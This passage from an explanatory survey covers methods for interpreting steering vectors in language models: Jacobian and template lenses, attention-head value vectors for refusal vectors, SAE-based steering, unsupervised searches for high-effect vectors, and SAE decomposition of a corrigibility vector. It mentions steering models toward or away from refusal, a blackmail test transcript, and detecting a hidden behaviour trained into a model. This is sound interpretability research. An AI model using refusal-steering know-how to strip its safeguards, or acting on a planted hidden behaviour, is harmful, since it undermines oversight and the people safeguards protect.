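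Real activations aren't Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues found that the resulting gap between the two slopes was largest in early layers. The final state also depends on activations at other positions, which correlate with h. A regression on h alone therefore attributes part of their influence to h, whereas the derivative holds them fixed. The theorem also doesn't cover the earlier example of two coordinates that are always equal, because their covariance matrix has no inverse.

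Comparing the tuned and Jacobian lenses doesn't isolate this difference, because the tuned lens also differs in its target, which is only the next token. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gives some further evidence. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages on varied topics that led up to the word. The researchers averaged the activations just before the word, subtracted the mean for the other words and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. This method uses correlations and no derivatives, yet performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on two-step questions with single-token intermediates. However, it sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The choice of training text may therefore matter as much as the choice between derivatives and regression.

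### A small share of the variance and a large share of the effect

Lens vectors capture only a small part of steering vectors built by difference in means. Gurnee and colleagues made these steering vectors for many concepts by asking the model to "Tell me about" each concept, recording the activation just before the answer, and subtracting the mean activation over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each steering vector by a weighted sum of 16 lens vectors, with no negative weights. The approximations explained a median of only 6 to 7% of the steering vectors' variance.

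They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another along different parts of the concept vectors.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| Part of the concept vectors that lens vectors can express | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

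Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to the same size, so these figures compare effects per unit of length, not how much each part contributes when someone adds the whole vector. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test is also somewhat circular, because lens vectors are by definition directions that make the model say particular words, and the test measured whether the model said them.

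The second objection applies less to two-step questions, because the model never says the intermediate concept. On these questions, the part that lens vectors can express accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their ordinary values during the run, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers converting it into something the lens can express.

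The remainder may be more important for other behaviour. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model then called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

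Variance is therefore a poor guide to what a vector does. An approximation could keep 93% of a concept vector's variance and still lose most of the vector's effect on which concept the model names. One that kept only the other 7% could miss whatever the model uses to write in the right language.

### Where readings fail

The Jacobian lens also lists only single tokens, so it gave just the fragment "black" in a transcript of a blackmail test. The template lens gave "blackmail" because its vocabulary can include words of several tokens, but someone has to choose that vocabulary in advance. Gurnee and colleagues also trained an "oracle lens" that produces whole phrases, but this required fine-tuning two more models.

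The list doesn't show how concepts relate either. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the list would look the same whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or eight spiders.

At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this comes from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise. Most readings in the first third of the network are like this. These layers may contain little that the model could put into words. It may also be that a single averaged matrix describes so many nonlinear layers badly, and Yan and colleagues found that the matrix's error grows with distance from the output. *U-Space* (2026) reports that a modified version called the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors during backpropagation, gives clearer readings of earlier layers.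 This suggests that the averaged matrix causes at least some of the problem.

A token's lens vector may also differ from the direction the model uses for the concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts with different questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. It was more likely to succeed when the original concept's lens vector was strongly present beforehand. The model may compute with small numbers without using anything the lens can express, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number tokens.

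The lens also gives the same ranking of tokens at every steering strength, because multiplying v by 10 multiplies J_l v by 10. Guo and colleagues' first-order predictions failed for large steps even with gradients from the prompt being tested, and the lens adds error by replacing those gradients with an average. The approximation is also less justified for an ordinary activation h, because J_l h treats the whole activation as a small change.

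Nanda expects errors in lens vectors to do more damage in interventions than in readings. Removing an imprecise vector takes away only part of the concept. Subtracting a larger multiple of it removes more of the concept but also enlarges the unwanted part of the edit.

### Exact linear maps for single inputs

An auditor studying a single prompt can use the Jacobian for that prompt instead of the average. For the France vector in the invented example, it would give "Paris" on the question about capitals, where the averaged lens gives "France". Compared with the averaged lens, the Jacobian for the prompt is better for predicting what the vector will do in that prompt but worse for naming the vector.

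In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) constructs another kind of map, a matrix called the detached Jacobian, which reproduces a model's whole output for one input almost exactly. The method changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts by treating some factors as constants at their current values. If the attention weights are constants, for example, attention takes a fixed weighted average. The method worked on several families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

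A linear map can reproduce an output exactly and still mispredict the effect of an edit. For example, write x² as x times x and hold one factor at 3. This gives the linear function 3x, which equals x² at x = 3, where both are 9. If x rises to 3.1, x² rises to 9.61, but 3x rises only to 9.3 because it leaves out the change in the fixed factor. The ordinary derivative at x = 3 is 6, which predicts 9.6. Golden's map is therefore suited to dividing an existing output among the parts of its input, while the ordinary Jacobian is better for predicting the effect of a small steering edit.

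### Tests on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda and two collaborators repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 passages and newly written test prompts. They consider the core claims replicated, but the results for the six prompt sets were mixed:

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated for readings and for swaps |
| Misspelt words | Replicated |
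| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step facts | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Couplets | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts matters most because it weakens the evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept. If swapping "Paris" for another capital always works better than swapping "France" for another country, the France vector may act only through its similarity to the Paris vector. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs like this one. The failures may also come from mistakes in the experiments or a weaker model. The replication shows that the lens can find unspoken content in another company's model, but it adds little support for the claims about multi-step reasoning.

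An independent researcher reported a clearer failure on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family. The researcher measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, it did better at 1 of 23 layers, with a median rank of about 220 against 221. Fitting the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 didn't change the outcome.

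This test measured next-token prediction, on which Gurnee and colleagues had already found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three. A lens could also score well with uninformative lists of tokens. When the researcher set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top token across the 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Using GPT-2 also favoured the logit lens, which works better there than on many other models.

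The researcher also measured how much probability each lens gave to tokens up to five positions ahead. Including later positions should help the Jacobian lens on this test, but it did worse at every distance, and in GPT-2 medium its disadvantage grew with distance. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, although the tokens that follow in a text are different from the unspoken concepts that the lens is meant to reveal.

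Two results suggest that the fitted matrix itself was poor. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so a few unusual positions had distorted the averaged matrix. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity to J_l improved next-token prediction at every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected lens slightly beat the logit lens. Before this correction, the largest components of J_l had given too much weight to grammar and punctuation.

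Neither experiment tested whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts in GPT-2 or whether swapping them changes its answers. Such a test would need two-step questions that GPT-2 can answer, and it may be too small to answer enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models have the same kind of internal representations. For a small model, it is therefore worth checking the lens on known intermediate concepts before using it to label a steering vector.

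## Measuring what a vector changes inside the model

The Jacobian lens can indicate which words a vector promotes, but not which parts of the model it affects. To find out, researchers apply the vector and record the changes in individual components or in the text the model then writes. Other researchers first search for vectors that cause large changes in later layers, then try to work out what those vectors mean.

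### What an attention head adds in response to a vector

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal vectors, which make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They built one vector per model by difference in means. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two more vectors, one by next-token prediction and one by comparing preferred with rejected responses.

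An attention head's QK (query-key) part computes its attention weights. Its OV (output-value) part multiplies the attended vectors by W_OV, the product of the head's value and output matrices. A steering vector could change the attention weights, the content the head moves, or both.

The second effect has a simple form. Suppose a researcher adds s at every position. The layer normalises the stream before the head reads it, so the head's input at position j is

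(h_j + s) ⊙ γ / r_j

where γ is the learned gain of this normalisation and r_j is the root mean square of h_j + s. The part that contains s is (s ⊙ γ) / r_j, which differs between positions only in length. The head multiplies it by the attention weight a_j, adds up the positions and applies W_OV. The contribution of s to the head's output is therefore

(Σ_j a_j / r_j) · svv_h(s), where svv_h(s) = (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

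Cheng and colleagues call svv_h(s) the steering value vector of head h. The sum in front is a single positive number that depends on the prompt. It changes how strongly the head adds the vector but not the order of the token scores, so applying the logit lens to svv_h(s) gives the same ranking for every prompt, without running any text. Sinii and colleagues had published a similar derivation that left out the normalisation.

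In the algebra from the start of this subject, the value vector corresponds to one route within J − I, which runs through a single head and then straight to the unembedding. It leaves out every route through two or more components. It also leaves out any change that adding s makes to the head's attention weights, and the change in r_j, which affects how strongly the head moves everything else in the stream.

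### Words from vectors that decode to nonsense

The refusal vector that Cheng and colleagues trained on Gemma by next-token prediction decodes to tokens such as "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet", but its value vector in one head of layer 16 decodes to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Llama's difference-in-means vector decodes to "istan", "Raymond" and "slang", while one of its value vectors in layer 15 decodes to "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". Computing value vectors isn't always necessary, as Qwen's refusal vector itself decodes to "illegal" and "unethical".

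A plausible explanation is that the vectors for Gemma and Llama represent refusal in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't use, and W_OV translates part of each vector into coordinates that the unembedding does use. This would be the milder of the two ways the logit lens can fail.

For one head in layer 17 of Gemma, the value vector's top tokens were incoherent until Cheng and colleagues reversed its sign, which produced words related to harm. Reversing the sign is equivalent to reading the ranked list of tokens from the bottom, so a researcher who read only the top tokens would have concluded that the head was unrelated to refusal. The head also had a strongly negative importance score, meaning that it worked against the steering, and it suppressed words that other heads promoted. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a vector which represents a concept well for some heads may unavoidably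 represent its opposite for others.

Cheng and colleagues selected the tokens they displayed from the top 20, so their examples look cleaner than the full lists. They also published the full lists, which vary in quality. For the layer-16 head, ten of the 20 tokens are forms of "prohibit" or "forbid", counting a fragment and a Chinese character, and several others concern prevention or safety, so the list supports its label. For another head, in layer 17, they displayed "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the other 17 tokens include "ciudad", "riffe", "seille" and "jButton", so the full list could support many labels.

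This selection is more of a concern because there are so many heads. From the steering layer onwards, Gemma has 88, Llama has 384 and Qwen has 512. The top-20 lists for all of Llama's heads would contain 7,680 tokens, and some of those would relate to refusal by chance. Choosing heads by importance score instead of by their words reduces this problem. A stronger check would be to pass random vectors through the same heads and count how often a reader finds relevant words in the resulting lists.

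A value vector is also specific to one combination of vector and head. The layer-16 head gave words about forbidding for all three Gemma vectors. A head in layer 25 gave harm-related words for two of them, but none in the top 100 for the third.

### Blocking one route at a time

A word list shows what a head would add to the stream, but not whether the addition affects refusal. Cheng and colleagues tested this by blocking one kind of effect at a time while the model wrote its response. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran each step without the vector, saved the attention weights and used them in the steered run. They froze the OV path in a similar way. To remove only the direct contribution of s to the value vectors, they subtracted the normalised s from the input to each head's value matrix, which leaves in place any changes that earlier components made in response to s. They did the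 same for the inputs to the MLPs.

The table gives the loss in steering performance over six tests, which covered three models and steering both towards and away from refusal.

| What they blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention patterns (QK) | 8.83% | 3–15% |
| All changes through the OV path | 64% | 47–96% |
| Value vectors only | 47% | 17–86% |
| Direct input of s to the MLPs | 45% | 23–76% |

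These refusal vectors therefore work mostly by changing the information the attention heads move, and only slightly by changing the attention weights. The value vectors alone account for about three quarters of the loss from freezing the OV path.

The losses can't be treated as shares of a total. The rows overlap, because freezing the OV path also blocks effects that reach a head through an earlier MLP. Refusal is also binary, so removing half of the vector's influence may leave the outcome unchanged or flip it.

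The averages don't show how much the models differ. When the vector was supposed to cause refusals, removing the value vectors reduced the steering effect by 86% in Llama but only 17% in Qwen. Removing the direct input to the MLPs reduced it by 60% in Qwen. In that test, the value vectors would be a reasonable summary of how steering works in Llama but a poor one in Qwen.

The small loss from freezing attention may also be specific to refusal, since Cheng and colleagues studied one concept at one layer per model. If a direction acts by changing where heads attend, as some SAE features do, value vectors would miss most of its effect. Freezing the attention patterns tests for this directly, so it is worth doing before relying on value vectors for a new concept.

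They also estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the steering effect by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by a gradient at the receiving component. They averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths between zero and full strength, so the estimate depends less on the response to a tiny change. When they kept the strongest 8 to 11% of connections and set the rest to their unsteered values, they recovered about 85% of the effect on token scores. Random sets with twice as many connections recovered less than 10%.

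### Measuring the effect in the model's text

An effect can also be measured at the other end, in what the model writes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, added a vector at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while the model wrote short continuations of a prompt, and collected other continuations without the vector. They then fed both sets of finished text back through the model as far as layer 12 and encoded the activations with an SAE. Averaging over all texts and positions gives

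y = E_steered[f(x)] − E_unsteered[f(x)]

where f(x) is the list of feature strengths. The result y has one number for each of the SAE's 16,384 features.

Because the activations come from rereading the text, y reflects what the model wrote, not how the vector changed later layers while the model was writing. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that feeding a steering vector directly to an SAE can give misleading results, and this method does not do that.

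In an example that Chalnev and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, one feature is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years, and the features that increase most include ones for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year. The month feature itself is not among the top ten. A label based on the texts that activate this feature would therefore be about months, even though its effects are about years. Steering with another feature, which is active on the word "say", increases a feature for "Hello".

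The feature that changed most in the month example has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. It increased more than three times as much as the next feature. Features like this appear near the top of several of the published lists. Leaving them out makes the lists easier to read but could hide a real change in something widespread, such as style.

Comparing effects can group features that look unrelated in the SAE. In an early experiment on a Gemma 1 model, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and looked for similar ones. By comparing effects, they found features for the bride and groom, the ceremony, the venue and photography. They found fewer features when they compared decoder vectors instead, and the only new ones concerned parents and siblings. They judged by eye which features belonged in the group, so the evidence is only suggestive.

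### Predicting effects and choosing vectors by them

Measuring a feature took 896 continuations, so covering the whole SAE takes about 15 million. Chalnev and colleagues therefore trained a linear function to predict the effects of any vector x of unit length:

ŷ = xM + b

The training data were 50,000 decoder vectors from a larger SAE and their measured effects. The researchers applied each vector at the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so that all the vectors disturbed the model about equally.

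The matrix M resembles an averaged Jacobian, with features of the written text in place of the final activation. Like the tuned lens, M is fitted by regression, but it is fitted to the results of interventions. M can therefore separate coordinates that always move together in ordinary text, as long as the training vectors move them separately. M also describes steering at practical strengths, where derivatives become unreliable. Its weakness is that one linear function has to fit the effects of all the vectors.

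SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS) uses M to construct a vector that increases a chosen feature j:

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

M_j, the column of M for that feature, points in the direction with the largest predicted effect on the feature. The offset b contains the predicted changes that are the same for every vector, and the second term is meant to counteract them.

The formula does not explicitly penalise changes to other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think that the choice of training strengths penalises them indirectly. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the limit on loss at a lower strength, so its measured effect on feature j is smaller, and M_j gives it less weight. They also tried what seems the more obvious method, solving for the vector with the pseudoinverse of M, but its average score was 0.12, against 0.36 for the formula.

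These scores come from nine topics, such as weddings and London. A language model gave each text one grade for being on topic and another for coherence. The score is the product of the two grades, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives each method's average score at its best strength.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder vector | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
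| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

Much of the gap in the smaller model comes from the London topic, where SAE-TS scored 0.538, difference in means 0.048 and the decoder vector 0.006. In the larger model, difference in means beat SAE-TS on four topics. The grading may also explain part of SAE-TS's advantage. Steering with the second term alone raised the coherence grade above that of unsteered text, and Chalnev and colleagues noticed that it made the model write more proper nouns, which the grader may have rewarded.

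Later methods target several features at once. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reused the trained predictors but chose the target from examples. They encoded texts with and without the desired behaviour, subtracted the average feature strengths, removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or respond mainly to the start of a text, and kept the few largest differences. In their own comparison, this method had an average score of 0.470 in the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.365 for SAE-TS, and 0.398 in the larger one, compared with 0.347. They steered only at layer 12, because each layer needs its own predictor and only those for layer 12 were public. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better steering from combining features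 with similar representations.

Using gradients takes less compute than training a predictor. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every direction on one output, such as the probability of an answer. Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlations, rank tests or probes. But a gradient covers only the output the researcher selects, while the predictor covers thousands of features, so the predictor is more useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know what a vector does.

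### How far one context resembles the average

An average effect is informative only if the effects on individual prompts resemble it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how closely they do for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added a feature's decoder vector at the last token of many short texts and recorded the changes in the output scores and in a second SAE at a later layer during the same run, before the model had written anything.

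For each text, Duan took the absolute cosine similarity between the change in output scores and the average change for that feature. In groups of features tested on new texts, the mean was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a cosine of 0.2, the component along the average change accounts for 4% of the squared length of the text's change.

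For the two larger models, a feature's average effect is a poor guide to its effect in a given text. This is a problem for any interpretation method that averages over contexts, including the Jacobian lens. However, Duan steered at a strength of 1, while Chalnev and colleagues' London vector, at the same layer of the same Gemma model, worked best at 100. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof about very large strengths suggests that larger strengths may produce more consistent effects.

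Some side effects can be predicted before steering. One predictor is crowding, the number of other decoder vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Crowding was the best single predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, but in Llama the best was the size of the feature's direct effect on the vocabulary scores. When Duan selected Llama features that should steer cleanly, they changed fewer later features for the same effect on the output (0.209 per unit, against 0.281 for those predicted to be messy), but their effects were not significantly more consistent across texts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also uses crowding, and describes a crowded feature that causes refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated one. In both studies, the vectors alone helped to predict how large or how clean an effect would be, but finding out what the effect was still required applying them.

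### Searching for vectors with large effects

The methods so far begin with a vector that someone has already chosen. In April 2024, the blog post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* proposed finding vectors by their effects, without specifying a behaviour in advance. The method, now known as MELBO, trains a vector θ at an early layer to change a later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, a simple version is

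maximise Σ_t ‖z_t(θ) − z_t(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where z_t(θ) is the later activation at position t after adding θ. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and forcing new vectors to be orthogonal to earlier ones adds variety.

If the vector's length R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. At lengths in between, some trained vectors gave fluent but clearly different text, while random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the ordinary response or left it unchanged. The post concludes that later layers must use any direction that has an unusually large effect for its length.

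That argument supports the claim that the direction matters to the computation, but it doesn't show what the direction means or that the model ever uses it on ordinary text. In one experiment, the method found 32 vectors in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and most of them only rephrased the model's response. But a vector trained on one arithmetic problem made a small Qwen base model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. The method also revealed a simple hidden behaviour that someone had trained into a model, but it failed to reveal subtler ones.

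*Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, replaces the training with linear algebra. Let J be the Jacobian from an early layer to a later one on a particular prompt. For small changes, the unit vector v with the largest effect is the one that maximises ‖Jv‖, which is the top right singular vector of J. Power iteration finds it without computing the whole matrix. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies by JᵀJ and rescales to unit length. Each round enlarges the component with the largest effect relative to the others, so it soon dominates. Finding the top 12 vectors for a pair of layers takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes. Covering every pair in Qwen3-8B for one prompt took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. *An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian from a layer to the output scores.

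In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared the linear method with MELBO on seven tests with Qwen3-14B. The linear method closely matched MELBO on token scores, but MELBO did slightly better on generated text. Both steered more strongly than difference-in-means vectors.

But large effects are often uninteresting. *Power Steering* filtered its vectors by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities. Some vectors that passed the filter changed only the formatting, or inserted one odd token before a nearly ordinary response. On prompts for code and stories, the method mostly found changes of style. The filter can also miss behaviours, because a vector v and its opposite −v produce changes of equal size, and the experiments tested only one of the two.

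Another limitation of singular vectors is that they are always orthogonal to each other. Suppose the later layers respond equally strongly, but in unrelated ways, to two directions 60 degrees apart. The top singular vector lies halfway between them, so steering with it mixes two effects, and neither original direction is among the singular vectors. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also finds that the curvature of the steering objective, meaning how quickly its slope changes along a direction, depends mainly on the Jacobian of the later layers and not on the behaviour the researcher chose. Directions to which a model is very sensitive may therefore keep turning up for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour.

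Interpreting a vector found by search requires reading the text it produces and testing it on other prompts. In *Power Steering*, one vector found using a single arithmetic prompt raised a small base model's accuracy on similar problems from 7.5% to 80%. Accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79% to 68%, so "better reasoning" would be too broad a name for the vector. On the arithmetic prompts, ordinary activations had a projection onto this vector 3.7 times as large as onto random vectors, compared with 0.6 times on prompts without mathematics. A second vector with a similar effect on accuracy had a ratio of 5.4 on the prompts without mathematics, which suggests a more general question-answering direction. Comparing projections in this way helps distinguish directions the model already uses from those that matter only when steering pushes the model into an unusual state.

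The results of other searches also need this sorting. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 small additions to a model's weights to produce new behaviours, and only five corresponded to a vector with an interpretable effect. A search can also return many vectors for one behaviour, as *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports.

### Cost, context and the missing MLPs

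| Method | Cost | Dependence on context | What it leaves unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering value vectors | One matrix product per head, plus gradients to choose the heads | Same word list for every prompt, at varying strength | MLPs, attention patterns and longer routes |
| Effects on SAE features of the text | Hundreds of short texts per vector, or a predictor trained for each layer | Average over continuations of a prompt | Where the effect arises, and anything without an SAE feature |
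| Search for large effects | About 15 passes per pair of layers, or an optimisation for each vector | Often a single prompt | What the vector means |

A researcher with one vector and little computing time can start with the value vectors. To find out what the model will write, it is better to measure the text it generates, ideally from prompts like the ones that matter. A search makes sense when there is no candidate vector and someone has time to read the results.

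The gap at the MLPs is the most serious one for value vectors, and Cheng and colleagues list it as a limitation. Across the seven model-vector combinations they studied, 47 to 57% of the strongest connections ended in an MLP, while only 12 to 33% ended in the value input of a head.

An MLP has no equivalent of the value vector because it is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and s raises the input by 1. In a prompt where the input was −2, the output stays at zero, but where it was 1, the output doubles. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and s changes the output of a different combination of them in each prompt. The MLP's response to s can therefore change direction as well as length, so no single list of tokens describes it.

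Measuring the text and searching for large changes in a later layer both include the MLPs' contribution, but neither method separates it from the rest. To examine that contribution directly, a researcher can run a prompt with and without s, record which neurons change, and project their output columns onto the vocabulary. The result applies only to that prompt. The researcher would still have to ablate the neurons that changed, because they may not affect the answer even if their output columns project onto a clear set of words.

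## Splitting a vector into sparse autoencoder features

A steering vector can mix several concepts, and a single name or list of tokens may leave some of them out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few features that researchers can label separately, so it seems well suited to picking out these concepts. Chalnev and colleagues used an SAE to describe the text a steered model writes. Feeding the steering vector itself into the SAE would take far less computation, but the resulting list of features can be almost entirely wrong.

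### Feeding a steering vector into the encoder

An SAE encodes an activation x as f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and rebuilds it as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training fits both steps to ordinary activations, but a steering vector built by difference in means is an average of differences v = h₊ − h₋, where h₊ comes from text with the concept and h₋ from text without it. Before σ, the encoder's scores for the two activations are W_enc h₊ + b_enc and W_enc h₋ + b_enc. Their difference is W_enc v, because the bias cancels. Feeding v into the encoder gives W_enc v + b_enc instead, so each feature's score is off by its bias.

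Mayne, Yang and Mahdi measured how much this matters in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from a dataset of 340 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a multiple-choice question, but one ends with the corrigible answer and the other with the alternative. One question, for instance, is whether the model consents to being made less helpful to users on a free plan. They averaged the difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter in layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B over 290 pairs, and used the other 50 to test how well the vector steers.

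They then passed the vector and a vector of zeros through an SAE with 16,384 features. The zero vector contains no information, so only the biases can activate features for it. The table lists the features that were among the five strongest for either vector.

| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
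| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | Not in top five | 11.84 |

Four of the corrigibility vector's top five features also appear for the zero vector, at almost the same strengths. Only feature 12695 might be informative about corrigibility. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, gave similar lists, with features 4888 and 15603 always the top two. Someone comparing the lists would wrongly conclude that refusal and sycophancy consist mostly of the same concepts.

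### Why a longer vector doesn't help

Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so W_enc v is small compared with the largest biases. Mayne and colleagues found that lengthening the vector to match a typical activation isn't enough, because activations also contain a default component that is present whatever the text. For example, ordinary activations have a large negative score for feature 4888 before the encoder adds the bias. The SAE has learned a large positive bias that offsets this score, so the feature stays close to zero on most text. Subtracting h₋ from h₊ removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

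Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's bias is 86 and that its row of W_enc gives −83 for h₊ and −86 for h₋. With the bias, the scores are 3 and 0, so the correct difference is 3. For v, the encoder computes 3 + 86 = 89. If the researcher makes v 20 times longer, the correct value is 60, but the encoder computes 146. The excess is 86 at every length, so it would be negligible only if v were far longer than any real activation. At that length, the biases and thresholds that keep most features at zero would also be negligible, and the list of active features would no longer be short.

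Subtracting the zero vector's strengths from the steering vector's partly corrects this. For features that both vectors activate, the subtraction recovers W_enc v. In the table above, it gives 5.98 for feature 4888 and −0.91 for feature 7589. The subtraction can't recover the values for features that stay at zero for either vector, which are the great majority of features.

### Missing features and false ones

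The encoder also can't output a negative number. If d_i is the decoder column of feature i, and the SAE rebuilds both activations well, then

v ≈ Σ_i (f_i(h₊) − f_i(h₋)) d_i

The coefficient in brackets is negative for any feature that is stronger on h₋. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. Mayne and colleagues also found that, for each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest average difference had negative coefficients. A share of about half is unsurprising, because swapping the two sets of prompts turns v into −v and reverses every sign. When the encoder receives v, it sets the features with negative coefficients to zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

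A negative coefficient can also make an unrelated feature appear in the decomposition. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector should have a negative coefficient for it. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either kind, but it points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Subtracting one unit of feature 14004 therefore adds 0.82 to the vector's projection onto feature 3517. The encoder gave feature 14004 a strength of zero and feature 3517 a positive strength. An auditor who looked up the label of feature 3517 would then describe the vector as adding a concept that is almost absent from the prompts used to compute it.

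It may be impossible to tell from the vector alone which description is right. Mayne and colleagues point out that the answer could depend on the activation the vector is added to. Adding v weakens feature 14004 if that feature is already active. Otherwise there is nothing to weaken, and v may activate feature 3517 instead. They did not test whether the model behaves differently in the two cases. If it does, even a perfect decomposition would apply only in certain contexts.

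### Finding the coefficients without the encoder

The decoder's columns are a dictionary of directions, and the encoder is only one way to choose how much of each to use. In April 2024 research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Lewis Smith proposed discarding the encoder and computing the coefficients with gradient pursuit. Gradient pursuit belongs to a family of algorithms that build up a sum one feature at a time. The simplest picks the dictionary vector with the largest inner product with the target, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until it has used a set number of features.

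Gradient pursuit removes the bias error because it never uses b_enc. It can recover negative components only if it allows negative coefficients. Suppose the target is exactly minus one unit of feature 14004. If negative coefficients are allowed, the algorithm picks feature 14004 with a coefficient of −1, which leaves no remainder. If not, it might pick feature 3517 with a coefficient of 0.82, which leaves a remainder of length 0.57 for other features to fill. Allowing negative coefficients still doesn't show which of two opposed features the model uses when the target lies between them.

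The method also tends to pick uninformative features. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024) applies it to task vectors, which resemble the function vectors described earlier. In some cases, roughly the first 30 features it chose were dense, meaning active on a large share of all text. This probably happened because a task vector is an average of activations rather than a difference between two averages, so it keeps the default component.

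They got better results by starting from the encoder's output and then adjusting the coefficients to lower the model's prediction loss on the task, with a penalty for using many features. In Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, this reduced the number of active features from about 100 to between 8 and 15. Many of the remaining features were clearly related to the task, and the new vector worked at least as well as the original. A later paper, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, also reports that a sparse sum of SAE features approximates task vectors well.

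However, the adjusted vector differs from the original, as it must if it performs better, and Kharlapenko and colleagues rate the method's faithfulness to the original as low. The method is therefore better for finding features that can cause a behaviour than for explaining how a particular vector causes it.

### Encoding both sides before subtracting

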